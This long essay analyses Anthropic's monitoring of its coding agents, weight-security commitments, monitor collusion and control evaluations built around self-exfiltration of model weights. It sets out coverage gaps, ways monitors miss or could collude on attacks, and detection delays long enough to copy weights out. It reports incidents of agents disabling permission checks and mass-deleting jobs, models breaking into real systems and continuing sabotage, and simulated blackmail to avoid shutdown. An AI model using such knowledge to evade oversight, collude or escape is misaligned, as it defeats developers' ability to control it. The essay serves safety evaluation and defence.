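In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to ASL-3 protections that would make the weights highly secure against most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, ordinary employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The commitment did not extend to protection against states that specifically target Anthropic, or against about ten other groups with comparable resources. An update of 14 May 2025 also excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders.

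For states and other highly capable groups, Anthropic's reason was that further testing should confirm that the model would add little to their ability to do harm. This may be a sensible way to decide which thieves to prioritize, but it does not apply to self-exfiltration, because a model of little use to an intelligence agency could still cause harm if it escaped.

The forum post that accused Anthropic of breaking its commitment relies on a narrow meaning of "insider". It argues that staff and executives at Amazon, Google and Microsoft are not Anthropic's insiders, so the exclusion does not cover them. It estimates a chance of about 6 per cent that, within a year, any of the three companies would consider it worth the risk to try to steal the weights.

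Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions, but that he could not discuss particular partnerships. He later said that the May update addressed the concern. A colleague agreed that the threat was out of scope, since people with authorised access at partner companies also count as insiders, and doubted that the partners had teams for stealing from their customers. The post's author objected that the policy's wording, which refers to access to systems that process weights, could then cover two or three thousand people, when he had expected 50 to 100. The colleague said he had understood the wording to mean authorised access to the weights themselves and did not know why it was broader.

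Another participant argued that Amazon's servers give employees no way to read customers' data, and that an outside review had found no gaps in this protection. The author answered that people with unlimited access to the hardware have a long history of successful attacks. Neither side showed whether anyone could extract Claude's weights in practice, so the accusation remains mostly a dispute about a definition.

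If Anthropic treated AI agents like employees, the policy's wording would exclude any agent with access to a machine that processes weights, while the narrower reading would exclude only agents authorised to use the weights themselves.

### What Level 5 would cost

Researchers who study a model's internals would lose the most time, because they need direct access to the weights. They could not edit code and immediately rerun it in the enclave, since every version would need testing and a signature. The protected rooms would normally have no windows and allow no wireless devices or video calls. Training one model across several sites might become impossible. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could exchange updates once a day on physical drives, but current training methods need much faster connections.

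The hardware is expensive partly because chip makers have to build the necessary features into the design before manufacturing begins. In Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation still depends on the host computer's processor, and manufacturers' threat models leave out physical attacks. Each link between sites also needs at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, and the buildings have to meet standards based on those for US intelligence facilities.

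The Task Force wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. That may be too late for its main use case, automated AI research. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says this research is likely to arrive before SL5 on the current path. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme to speed up the work. Without such a programme, models may write much of the software for the enclaves meant to contain them.

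## How Anthropic monitors its own coding agents

Anthropic's coding agents edit files and run commands on the company's machines every day. Another model checks some of this work, and a few people read a small part of what that model flags. Anthropic described this arrangement in its February 2026 risk report, when Claude Opus 4.6 was the model its staff used most.

### From a command to a researcher

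Suppose an employee asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to fix a failing test, and the agent tries to copy a file to another machine. If the employee has already allowed that kind of command, it runs immediately. Otherwise, Claude Code usually shows the employee the command and waits for approval.

Anthropic doesn't expect much from human review of commands. Almost every command that people review is harmless, so they approve commands with little care and may let a bad one through if it looks even superficially relevant to the task. Most users also let the tool change code and run simple commands, such as tests, without asking. Other agents work with no user watching. Anthropic sandboxes some of these but not all, and small prototypes occasionally run from employees' development environments, usually with restricted permissions.

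After the command has run, a monitor may review it. In February the monitor was Claude Opus 4.5, the predecessor of the model it monitored. For more than 90 per cent of employees, it ran on at least 10 per cent of code edits and commands. The others had opted out, for example because they used the tool on customers' data, which needs privacy protections the monitor did not yet have. Each time the monitor runs, it processes the whole trajectory, meaning the series of actions that led up to the latest one.

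The supervisor flagged about 10,000 cases a week. A less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, discarded those that matched common types of false alarm. It then summarised the remaining transcripts and condensed its summaries in stages until they were short enough for a person to read. A researcher read these summaries and about 20 transcripts a week, or about one transcript for every 500 flags.

If the researcher finds something strange, staff decide how much effort to spend on it. Anthropic is more likely to assign a team to a major recurring problem than to a rare failure with no clear path to catastrophe. By February, neither the supervisor nor the staff had found any action in real use that would contribute significantly to any of the report's eight pathways towards catastrophe, which include self-exfiltration.

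### What 10 per cent coverage can catch

The supervisor flagged 91 per cent of the attacks in Anthropic's main test, which used artificial transcripts. This figure is its recall, the share of harmful actions it flags among those it looks at. Its coverage, the share of actions it looks at, was at least 10 per cent. For n harmful acts that each have a separate chance of detection,

chance of at least one flag = 1 − (1 − coverage × recall)^n

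The chance of flagging a single act is 0.10 × 0.91, or about 9 per cent. The chance of at least one flag rises to about 61 per cent for ten acts and 99 per cent for fifty, so a model that misbehaves regularly will almost certainly set off a flag. A better supervisor would barely improve the chance of catching a single act, since even perfect recall would raise it only to 10 per cent.

The supervisor is more likely to flag a harmful action if it happens early in a session, because the supervisor reads whole trajectories. Suppose an agent runs a harmful command and then takes 20 more actions. The chance that the supervisor runs on at least one of these 21 actions is 1 − 0.9^21, or 89 per cent. If it judges the command the same way every time, the chance of a flag is 81 per cent. The chance is only 9 per cent for a command at the very end of a session. But long transcripts are harder to judge,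 and Anthropic's monitors missed more in them in later tests.

The figures for ten and fifty acts may be too high, because whatever made the supervisor miss the first act is often present in the later ones too. Suppose the supervisor always misses 9 per cent of attack types and always recognises the rest. A model that picks one type at random and uses it fifty times would be flagged about 90 per cent of the time, and further repetition could not raise this above 91 per cent. Monitoring does not cover employees who have opted out, so repetition makes no difference for them.

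Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an April assessment of the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, argues that a misaligned model would probably try more than once. Suppose the model has n good opportunities and attacks at each with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of attacking exactly once is highest when p is 1/n, but even then it is only (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is 44 per cent for three opportunities and approaches 37 per cent as n grows. The rest of the time, the model attacks either never or at least twice.

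This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the remainder includes many cases in which the model never attacks. With many opportunities, the model makes no attack 37 per cent of the time, exactly one 37 per cent of the time, and two or more 26 per cent of the time. When it attacks at all, 58 per cent of the time it does so only once. A model less inclined to attack would be even more likely to stop at one if it did attack. Anthropic makes an exception for attacks that make later ones less likely, which may include self-exfiltration, since a model that had already copied its weights out would have little reason to do it again.

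In February Anthropic expected an escape to start with a fairly small number of highly suspicious actions. Five such actions in separate sessions, each with a 9 per cent chance of detection, would produce at least one flag 38 per cent of the time. Failed attempts would add to the evidence, and Anthropic thought its monitoring would more likely than not detect an escape attempt.

This kind of monitoring suits misbehavior that does serious damage only if it continues for a long time. A model that sabotages research through hundreds of small errors has to go unnoticed hundreds of times, and Anthropic says that a handful of clear detections could lead it to withdraw the model or modify it heavily. Doing so would stop the sabotage but would not recover weights that had already been exfiltrated.

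### The cost of false alarms

Checking every action would raise the chance of catching a single act from 9 to 91 per cent. It would also produce far more flags than the 10,000 a week Anthropic already had. If each flag took ten minutes to read, those 10,000 would occupy about 42 people full time. At that rate, the 20 transcripts that the researcher read would take less than three and a half hours.

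Nearly all flags are false alarms because harmful actions are rare. Suppose that one action in a million is harmful, and that the supervisor flags 91 per cent of harmful actions and 1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of a million actions, it would flag about 10,000 harmless ones and usually the harmful one. A researcher who read 20 of these flags at random would have a 0.2 per cent chance of finding the harmful action, so catching harmful actions depends almost entirely on the software that decides which flags people see.

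By February, Anthropic had tested the supervisor but not the filter after it. In April it reported a small test of a later version. Staff planted five attack transcripts in a day of ordinary traffic, and the stages after the first monitor, which remove about 95 per cent of flags, surfaced four of them. Five transcripts are too few for a reliable estimate, but if the true rate were 80 per cent, the chance that a single act in February's system reached the researcher would be about 7 per cent rather than 9.

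The later stages also failed to pass on two real cases that the monitor had flagged, in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. These stages probably dropped the cases because they prioritized the most dangerous kinds of behavior. That may be reasonable, but it means staff can miss accidents that show how much damage an agent can do.

When Anthropic let one of its monitors reason in writing before giving a verdict, the monitor caught more attacks in most tests, but the share of ordinary traffic it flagged rose from 0.3 to 1 per cent. People who see many false alarms can come to dismiss real ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that reviewers mistook some automated warnings about flawed training environments for false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

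### Wider coverage in April and August 2026

By April, Anthropic had two monitors, both based on Opus 4.6. The first reads only what the agent writes, including its reasoning. It checks every output from the most common agent programs, and 5 per cent of other outputs that include reasoning and show signs of tool use. The second also reads the material the agent was given, which gives it more context but also more text to process. It checks everything the first monitor flags, plus a random sample whose size depends on the kind of traffic.

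The table applies February's recall of 91 per cent to each sampling rate, to show the effect of coverage alone.

| Traffic | Share sampled | One act | Ten acts | Fifty acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code edits and commands, February | 10% | 9% | 61% | 99% |
| Actions from the most common agent programs, April | 25% | 23% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use, April | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 8.7% |
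| All other traffic, April | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.9% |

For the most common agent programs, the output monitor improves on these odds. It flagged 72 per cent of the individual passages of misaligned reasoning that Anthropic wrote for a test, so even a single act now has a good chance of being flagged if the agent states its intention in its reasoning. But Anthropic also found that Mythos Preview was more reliable than earlier models at keeping its aims out of its reasoning. Google DeepMind faces the same limit. In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, it proposed an automated monitor for a model's written reasoning, but conceded that developers may need further measures once a model can plan effectively without writing its plans down.

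Researchers at Anthropic now read about 50 trajectories a week instead of 20. The company said its monitors covered most agentic use but left gaps that a sufficiently aware model could predict, and that there were simple ways to disable the monitors. The context monitor caught almost nothing against the best strategy a human tester devised. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to find these weaknesses by itself. It left the details out of the public report so that later models would not learn them from training data. This protection may not last, because a more capable model could find more of the weaknesses by itself.

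According to rud.is, the August risk report kept the same sampling rates and moved the context monitor to the newer Claude Opus 4.8. About half of the text from common agent programs reached that monitor. The report also described an incident that no monitor could have caught, because the employee's AI use was neither logged nor monitored. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

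The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts Anthropic's claim that it would notice serious misbehavior. He cites test runs in which Claude models had unintended internet access and broke into real systems. Anthropic discovered these incidents only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records. The objection is strong, although it concerns tests more than everyday coding. Anthropic says it had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts after the fact. A sample of 0.2 per cent of runs would have less than a 1 per cent chance of including any of the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of agents built on its best models.

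### Whether the supervisor is a trusted model

Anthropic's system resembles trusted monitoring, since an older model checks a newer one and people review a limited number of cases. Strictly, though, a trusted monitor must be either weak or well understood, and Opus 4.5, the monitor here, is hard to call weak. It had been Anthropic's leading model only months before, and the company chose it because it was good at monitoring. Earlier, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had monitored Opus 4 in its early use, and Sonnet 4 had done the same for Opus 4.5. Each change of monitor improved detection but made it harder to justify trusting the monitor on the grounds that it was weak.

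The case for trusting Opus 4.5 therefore has to depend on how well Anthropic understands it. In April, Anthropic argued that its models up to and including Opus 4.6 could not reliably hide misaligned goals across heavy use, and that it would have expected to see warning signs if they had such goals. This is reasonable evidence, but it applies equally to Opus 4.5 and to Opus 4.6, the model it supervises. Opus 4.6 probably has no hidden goals for Opus 4.5 to catch unless the argument is wrong, in which case Opus 4.5 may have hidden goals too.

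Some of the monitoring probably did not fit the definition of trusted monitoring. If an employee was still coding with Opus 4.5 in February, the monitor was a copy of the model it was checking. That is untrusted monitoring, and it adds the risk that the two copies might collude. The monitoring fit the definition better in April, when Opus 4.6 began to monitor Mythos Preview. Anthropic describes the capability gap between these two models as larger than the gaps between earlier releases. A larger gap makes it easier to regard the monitor as the less dangerous model, but it also makes the monitor more likely to fail to understand what it reads.

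The February filter, Sonnet 4.5, is easier to trust because it is less capable than either Opus model. But it also determined which of the supervisor's flags a person might see, so a subtle attack flagged by the more capable supervisor could still get past the filter.

### Reading afterwards or blocking beforehand

The supervisor reads an action only after it has run. This is often soon enough, because staff can remove bad code or restore deleted files. But Anthropic wrote in April that after-the-fact review is unsuitable for irreversible actions. Copying the weights is one of these, because once a complete copy is on someone else's computer, the developer can learn of the loss from a flag but cannot undo it.

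Between February and April, Anthropic lowered its rating of internal monitoring from moderate to weak as a protection against self-exfiltration, even though the monitors were covering more traffic. In its August report, Anthropic made separate arguments about irreversible and reversible threats. According to thezvi, the irreversible threats are self-exfiltration and persistent rogue internal deployment.

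A blocking check holds an action until a monitor or a person has approved it. If the monitor detects an attempt to copy the weights, the copying never starts. But every false alarm interrupts someone's work. If 1 per cent of actions triggered false alarms, an agent would complete a 100-action task without interruption only 37 per cent of the time. A developer can tune the monitor to flag fewer actions, but it will then miss more attacks.

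Blocking only a few kinds of action and leaving the rest for later review makes more sense. Ordinary coding rarely requires access to the model weights, so a developer could hold every command that touches them for approval without slowing most people down. Approval requests would also be rare enough for people to take them seriously, unlike the routine requests that Anthropic's staff approve with little thought.

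Anthropic already blocks some actions. People review code before it enters the company's shared codebases, and the most autonomous agents run either in a sandbox or under a classifier, a model that can block an action before it runs. As of April, Anthropic had not tested the sandboxes or the classifiers against self-exfiltration, and it thought Mythos Preview could probably get past at least one of them. These controls may still stop less determined misbehavior. rud.is reports that blocking controls added after the mass deletion would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping their permission checks. In August, Anthropic introduced a classifier that blocks attempts to escape from test environments before they run.

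Even fast detection can leave a long delay before anyone acts. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which the company's monitoring system flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. The total of up to 2 hours and 48 minutes is about as long as it would take to send out two terabytes of weights, compressed 16-fold, at 100 megabits a second. Most of the delay came after the review began, so a faster monitor would have saved little time. Pausing the agent automatically when the monitor flagged it would have saved much more, and a lower egress limit would give the reviewer longer to decide.

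## Monitors as capable as the model they watch

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic usually used the same model to run its coding agents in everyday use and to monitor them, so Claude Opus 4 often monitored copies of itself. Anthropic (2025) disclosed this in a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4. For a time, Opus 4 also reviewed proposed changes to parts of Anthropic's shared code. However, an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, reviewed more than 95 per cent of the roughly 15,000 sessions in Opus 4's first week of internal use.

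Using a monitor as capable as the model it watches is called untrusted monitoring. If Opus 4 had hidden aims, its monitor probably had them too. Developers accept that risk mainly because a much weaker monitor may not understand what a stronger model is doing.

### Why Anthropic moved to stronger monitors

An agent could edit a settings file so that a nightly backup goes to an address outside the company's network. A weak monitor may mistake this for routine maintenance, while one with knowledge of the network's layout could detect that the address is external. The edit is harmful only in combination with other facts, and a more capable agent can combine more of them.

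Anthropic's monitors caught more attacks as the company upgraded them from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 and then Opus 4.5. In a test using artificial transcripts of subtle attacks, Sonnet 3.7 flagged 50 per cent of the attacks, at a threshold that also flagged about 0.1 per cent of ordinary internal traffic. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 flagged 91 per cent in a test it described in the same words. On simpler attacks supplied by the UK AI Security Institute, the detection rate rose from 70 to 100 per cent.

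These figures may exaggerate the difference between the models. Anthropic had expanded its tests in the meantime. It also gave no false-alarm rate for Opus 4.5, which matters because a monitor that flags more of everything will also flag more attacks. Flags had risen from about ten a week in 2025 to about 10,000, partly because staff were using the agents more.

The pilot report also gives some reasons to think a weaker monitor can be enough. When Anthropic checked, a copy of the agent caught artificial attacks only about as well as a weaker model did. The company thought a monitor much weaker than Opus 4 would probably catch most of the failures it was worried about.

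In another test, Sonnet 3.7 monitored agents that had been told to complete a hidden harmful task alongside their ordinary work. When Sonnet 3.7 could not read the agents' written reasoning, Opus 4 completed the hidden task without being suspected in 17 per cent of runs, and a copy of Sonnet 3.7 did so in 11 per cent. When Sonnet 3.7 could read the reasoning, Opus 4's success rate fell to zero because it kept mentioning the task despite clear instructions not to. Developers can rely less on Mythos Preview making such slips.

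How much risk of collusion to accept for a better monitor depends on how many harmful acts the agent needs. As an illustration, suppose that a weaker monitor flags 50 per cent of harmful acts and a stronger one 91 per cent, and that both see everything. Suppose also that if the agent is misaligned, there is a 20 per cent chance that the stronger monitor deliberately ignores all its harmful acts. For n acts,

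weaker monitor's chance of at least one flag = 1 − 0.5^n

stronger monitor's chance of at least one flag = 0.8 × (1 − 0.09^n)

| Harmful acts | Weaker monitor | Stronger monitor that may collude | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 73% | 86% |
| 2 | 75% | 79% | 95% |
| 3 | 88% | 80% | 97% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 80% | over 99.9% |

For a single act, the stronger monitor is better unless its chance of colluding is above 45 per cent. For three or more acts, the weaker one does better, because a colluding monitor stays silent however many acts it sees. Copying the weights might take only a few acts, so there is more reason to use the stronger monitor against self-exfiltration than against slow sabotage of research. Using both monitors works better than using either alone, but the developer has to pay for both and handle the false alarms from both. The table probably overstates the weaker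 monitor's performance, since a monitor that cannot understand a type of attack will miss it every time.

### What collusion would require

A monitor colludes if it recognises a harmful act and lets it pass in order to help the model that committed it. Collusion would be hard to spot because monitors pass nearly everything they read.

To collude, the models would need a shared aim. Two copies of the same model are the most likely to have one, but they can share a flaw without sharing an aim. For example, an agent may cheat only to finish its task, and a copy of it assigned to catch cheating might work just as hard at that. Collusion is more of a danger if the copies share a goal beyond their own tasks, such as preventing the developer from retraining them.

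The monitor would also have to judge that the act was real and not a test, that it served the shared aim, and that nobody else was likely to report it.

The models would then have to agree without open communication, because people and other monitors can read their ordinary messages. Copies of the same model might not need to communicate, because each could work out what the other would probably do, much as two people who lose each other in a shop may both go back to the entrance. The agent would still be taking a risk, since one report from the monitor could lead the developer to withdraw the model. But OpenAI's agents did cooperate with each other during the July 2026 incident.

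A monitor can also let harm pass without colluding with the agent. A copy of the agent tends to share its blind spots, so it may overlook a mistake for the same reason the agent made it. A monitor may also mislabel transcripts to pursue its own goals. In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, frontier models did this to influence what happened later.

Models may also go along with misconduct already under way. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that an outside partner had placed models partway through AI research that already contained small acts of sabotage. An early version of Mythos Preview was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue the sabotage. The earlier acts were artificial, and continuing work that appears to be one's own is different from excusing another model's misconduct. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model will object to sabotage it comes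 across.

### Making collusion harder

Developers can plant known attacks in a monitor's ordinary work and check whether it flags them. A monitor that can't tell planted attacks from real ones risks being caught whenever it deliberately lets one pass. But monitors also miss attacks by mistake, which makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose a monitor misses 9 per cent of attacks by mistake and deliberately passes a tenth of the rest. It would miss about 18 out of 100 planted attacks instead of 9, and staff would probably notice. If it recognised 95 per cent of the planted attacks as tests and passed none of those deliberately, it would miss only about 9.5 out of 100. Staff would need tens of thousands of planted attacks to detect the difference.

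Planted cases therefore have to be realistic, which takes skill, and staff have to replace them before models learn to recognize them. Recognizing a test seems to affect behavior. When Anthropic suppressed Mythos Preview's internal representations of being in a test, some kinds of misaligned behavior increased modestly, though deception and power-seeking changed little.

A monitor from another developer or a separate training run is less likely to share a hidden aim with the agent. This defence assumes that different training produces different flaws, which is only partly true because developers train on much of the same text with similar methods. In earlier simulations, Lynch and colleagues found agentic misalignment, including blackmail to avoid a shutdown, in models from across the industry. However, models that share a flaw may not be disposed to help each other.

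Using another developer's model might mean sending a competitor transcripts full of internal code and plans. A company could avoid this by running a model with published weights on its own machines, if it could find one good enough. Training a separate monitor from scratch would keep everything in-house but cost a great deal. The monitors Anthropic has described are all Claude models, and they are not fully independent of one another. Early in Opus 4.6's training, for example, Anthropic used transcripts from earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, so a flaw could pass from one model to the next.

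Developers can also withhold information that the monitor doesn't need. The monitor can usually judge a command without knowing which model wrote it, although a monitor that is a copy of the agent might recognise its own style. Leaving out the agent's commentary gives the agent less opportunity to influence the verdict, but that commentary may contain the clearest evidence of what the agent intends. One of Anthropic's monitors reads only what the agent writes, so it would have little to judge without the agent's words.

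Having people read a random sample of transcripts is the only one of these defences that doesn't depend on a model's verdict. The sample has to include transcripts that the monitor passed, because someone who reads only flagged cases will never see what a colluding monitor let through. The reader also has to recognise the harm, which becomes less likely as models do more specialised work. People read slowly, which limits the size of the sample. If a researcher reads 100 random transcripts and finds nothing wrong, that is good evidence that no more than about 3 per cent of all transcripts contain a problem, but weak evidence against a problem that occurs in one in 10,000. Sampling more heavily from sessions that involved access to the weights would make better use of reviewers' time.

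### The evidence from Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic argued in February 2026 that collusion was unlikely to have distorted its training and testing of Opus 4.6, in which Claude models often acted as judges. Some of its evidence came from tests of self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own work. Anthropic told models that they were grading their own outputs, which it does not tell judges in real use, so bias could appear more easily. Sonnet 4.5 showed a modest preference for its own work when quality was ambiguous, while Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 showed effectively none.

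Testing whether a model favours its own work is useful for finding unfair graders, but it is weak evidence about collusion. A colluding model would gain nothing by favouring its own ordinary work and might attract attention, so it could grade fairly thousands of times and still not report another copy for stealing the weights. Conversely, a model that rates its own writing a little too highly might readily report such a theft.

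Anthropic's researchers also spent tens of hours reading transcripts that models had judged. They chose a substantial minority of these without relying on the models' scores, for example by random sampling. They found few important misses and no warning signs of deliberate tampering with scores. This is better evidence because it concerns the judges' actual work, but a sample this small could easily miss rare collusion. The review also mostly covered judges used in training and behavioral tests, and Anthropic said it had read only a small handful of transcripts from one model-graded sabotage test.

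In the most relevant tests, a model monitored another copy of itself and had the chance to overlook that copy's bad behavior. Anthropic saw nothing concerning, but the samples were small, and the evidence that Claude models don't cover for each other depended largely on the judgement of another Claude model, Opus 4.5, which did most of the grading. In the pilot report, Anthropic had described the misbehavior in similar tests of Opus 4 as often "cartoonish", and thus easy to recognise as a test. It said that most of its confidence in Opus 4 as a monitor came from other evidence about the model's goals.

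In February, Anthropic argued that models had little opportunity to coordinate, partly because agents message one another in plain text on channels that employees or automatic monitors watch. If a complex plan spread to hundreds of copies over a few days, a person would probably come across it, and most routes to catastrophe would take at least that long to become irreversible. This argument is reasonable for large conspiracies but less reassuring for an agent and a monitor that reach the same conclusion separately, since they have no plan to spread. Copying the weights could also take only hours if the limit on outgoing data were too high.

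Anthropic also doubted that its models could plan much without writing down their reasoning. Without written reasoning, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 solved about half of maths problems that take people 2.4 minutes, or 3.3 minutes if the prompt repeated the problem. They probably couldn't devise a complicated scheme silently, but deciding not to flag a transcript may require very little thought.

As another precaution, Anthropic did not train Opus 4.6 directly to score well with its monitors, because that might have taught it what they fail to flag. However, model judges with different prompts provided some of its rewards on ordinary tasks, so it had some practice in getting good scores from similar models.

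In April, Anthropic repeated most of this case for Mythos Preview but left out the self-preference tests. It added that the monitor scenarios were written by a model and were "likely not particularly realistic". It also put less weight on its experience with earlier models because the jump in capability was larger.

By then, Anthropic had read some of its monitors' reasoning and believed that they disclosed what they noticed. This is more direct evidence than a self-preference score, but researchers cannot easily check whether a monitor noticed something it never wrote down. According to thezvi's commentary on the August report, Anthropic had exposed its models' reasoning to a good deal of grading pressure in training. Such pressure can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, which would make a monitor's reasoning less reliable as evidence of its honesty.

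The April report also includes a test on three models that Anthropic had deliberately trained to be misaligned. The monitor flagged all three. This is encouraging evidence that a well-behaved monitor can catch a misaligned agent, but a test of collusion would need a monitor that had a reason not to flag the agent.

By August, according to thezvi, Anthropic's argument relied heavily on the claim that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic acknowledged that this claim might be wrong, and that many of its other claims would then fail too. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now, but points out that the evidence comes from tests that a model with such capabilities might recognise. In the same report, according to rud.is, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". thezvi attributes the change to increased uncertainty.

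## Control evaluations with copying the weights as the side task

In a control evaluation, the attacking model gets an ordinary job and a side task, which is a hidden harmful goal it must achieve without getting caught. For self-exfiltration, the side task is to copy a stand-in for the weights to a machine that represents the outside world. The developer can then measure how often the safeguards fail without waiting for a real attempt.

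Anthropic's published results cover sabotage more generally. They provide indirect evidence about self-exfiltration, because the same monitors would have to catch it, but little evidence about the barriers around the weights.

### What happens in a run

Suppose the ordinary task is to speed up a slow data-processing program. Staff build a small copy of the company's network, with realistic files and logs, a storage server that holds the dummy weights, and a machine that stands in for an outside computer. The attacker, or red-team model, receives both the ordinary task and the side task of copying the weights, along with a warning that a monitor will check its work. The monitor receives only what it would see in everyday use and is not told whether the run includes a side task.

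Staff also decide in advance what happens after a flag. The run can stop at once, pause until a person has looked at it, or continue while the flag waits in a queue. This choice can matter more than the quality of the monitor. If copying the weights takes 20 minutes and reviewers need an hour to respond, every copy will finish even if the monitor catches every attempt, unless a flag stops or pauses the run.

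At the end, a program checks whether the ordinary task is complete and how much of the dummy file has reached the outside machine. Staff repeat the test with many ordinary tasks. They also run the ordinary tasks without the side task to see how the monitor responds to honest work.

*SHADE-Arena* summarizes an evaluation of this type that Anthropic uses. A run counts as a "stealth success" if the model completes the side task and the monitor doesn't flag it. That scoring suits sabotage that staff can reverse after a flag. A self-exfiltration test should also count a run against the safeguards if the monitor flags it only after all the weights have left.

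### Three results that belong together

A developer should report how often the model completes the side task uncaught, how often the monitor flags honest work, and how much useful work the model still does under the safeguards. They can easily improve any one of these while worsening the others, as these invented figures show.

| Safeguards | Side task succeeds uncaught | Honest work flagged | Useful work that survives |
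|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| Monitor that flags only clear cases | 12% | 1% | 99% |
| Monitor that flags anything odd | 2% | 20% | 80% |
| No network access | 0% | 0% | 30% |

Cutting off the network gives perfect scores in the first two columns but leaves the agent able to do less than a third of its job. The more suspicious monitor looks good if the developer reports only the first column, but it interrupts one honest job in five. Employees would probably look for ways to switch it off, and the 2 per cent figure would then no longer describe the company's real protection.

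To fill in the last column, staff divide the number of ordinary tasks the agent completes with the safeguards on by the number it completes with them off. The agent should have no side task in these runs, because an agent pursuing one may neglect its ordinary work.

Anthropic's April 2026 figures for Claude Mythos Preview cover two of the three results. *Covert Capabilities*, a summary of the model's system card, reports that in one set of tests, the rate at which the model succeeded without being caught fell from 11.4 to 2.7 per cent when the monitor reasoned in writing before its verdict. The same change roughly tripled the flags on ordinary traffic. The third result, lost work, matters less for a monitor that reads actions afterwards, but a developer that wanted the monitor to block actions would have to measure it too.

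### Choices that decide the result

It is better to report separately how often the attacker reaches the weights file, moves part of it, and moves all of it, because each stage tests a different safeguard. Suppose that in 200 runs the attacker reaches the dummy weights 40 times, moves part of them 10 times and moves all of them once. A developer that counted only complete copies would report a success rate of 0.5 per cent. That figure leaves out that the access controls failed in a fifth of the runs, and that the egress limit or the monitor had to stop nearly all of those attempts. If someone later loosened the limit, the success rate could rise sharply even with the same attacker.

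Copying two terabytes of weights at 100 megabits a second takes 44 hours, which is too long to repeat hundreds of times. A two-gigabyte dummy file takes 160 seconds at the same speed, but the response time then has to shrink in proportion. A three-hour response becomes 11 seconds, which is too fast for any human reviewer. Staff can instead use the small file to test the attacker and the monitor, time the human response in separate drills, and combine the two results by calculation.

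The attacker should have the same permissions and network limits as agents in everyday use. If it has fewer permissions, a good result may only show that the test restricted the attacker more than the company restricts its agents. Extra permissions make the test harder for the controls to pass, which gives a useful margin of safety, provided the developer reports them.

The weights in the test have to be dummies, because a model that managed to copy the real ones would have escaped. A file of random numbers may be enough, but a capable model might notice that it is worthless and behave differently. The weights of a small model that anyone can already download are more convincing, and losing them would do no harm. The test also has to run in an isolated network, and staff need to check the isolation before they start, since a misconfigured connection let Claude models reach real companies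 in the incidents that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers.

A side task that nobody could complete would make any safeguard look perfect, so only runs in which the attacker could have succeeded provide evidence about the monitor. Staff can check whether the task is possible by switching the monitor off and counting how often the attacker succeeds, or by having a skilled person attempt it.

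Finally, the attacker has to be strong enough to represent future models, because developers usually replace their best model sooner than their safeguards. An ordinary model may also refuse to attack, which would look like a success for the safeguards. Anthropic avoided this in one of its April tests by using a "helpful-only" model, a version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Developers can also strengthen an attacker by training it on similar tasks, giving it more time, telling it how the safeguards work, or letting people help it.

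### Four small tests of Anthropic's supervisor

In February 2026 Anthropic reported four pilot tests of the supervisor that checked its coding agents. In each test, the supervisor read transcripts of attacks written or generated beforehand, so no attacker was responding to it. The last column gives the lowest true recall reasonably compatible with each result.

| Where the transcripts came from | Number | Recall | Lower limit |
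|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial transcripts of subtle attacks, with tool results written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 187 | 91% | 87% |
| Simple attacks generated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the UK AI Security Institute | 37 | 100% | 92% |
| Other attacks, from MATS scholars at the safety lab Apollo Research | 46 | 98% | 90% |
| Real transcripts that people edited by hand | 5 | 100% | 55% |

The lower limits are one-sided 95 per cent limits. If the true recall is r, the chance that the supervisor catches all n attacks is r^n. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives

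lower limit = 0.05^(1/n)

This limit is 0.55 for five attacks and 0.92 for 37. A supervisor that missed 45% of attacks would catch all five about 5% of the time. The other two limits need a longer formula because the supervisor missed some attacks in those cases.

The most realistic test was also the smallest, with only five transcripts. Anthropic chose them because the agent had good opportunities to do harm, and people then edited them to change what it did. Making such cases takes skilled work, whereas a model can write hundreds of artificial ones. The five cases could have been harder for a monitor to catch, since nobody refined the edits by testing them on one.

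These limits account for chance variation in the sample but not for unrepresentative attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which generated the simple attacks, was several releases older than Opus 4.6, the model the supervisor had to watch. Pooling the four sets into 275 cases would narrow the limits without giving a better idea of how the supervisor would perform against Opus 4.6. More encouragingly, recall on the simple attacks stayed at 100 per cent when the testers removed the agent's own messages, so the supervisor did not depend on the agent's account of what it was doing.

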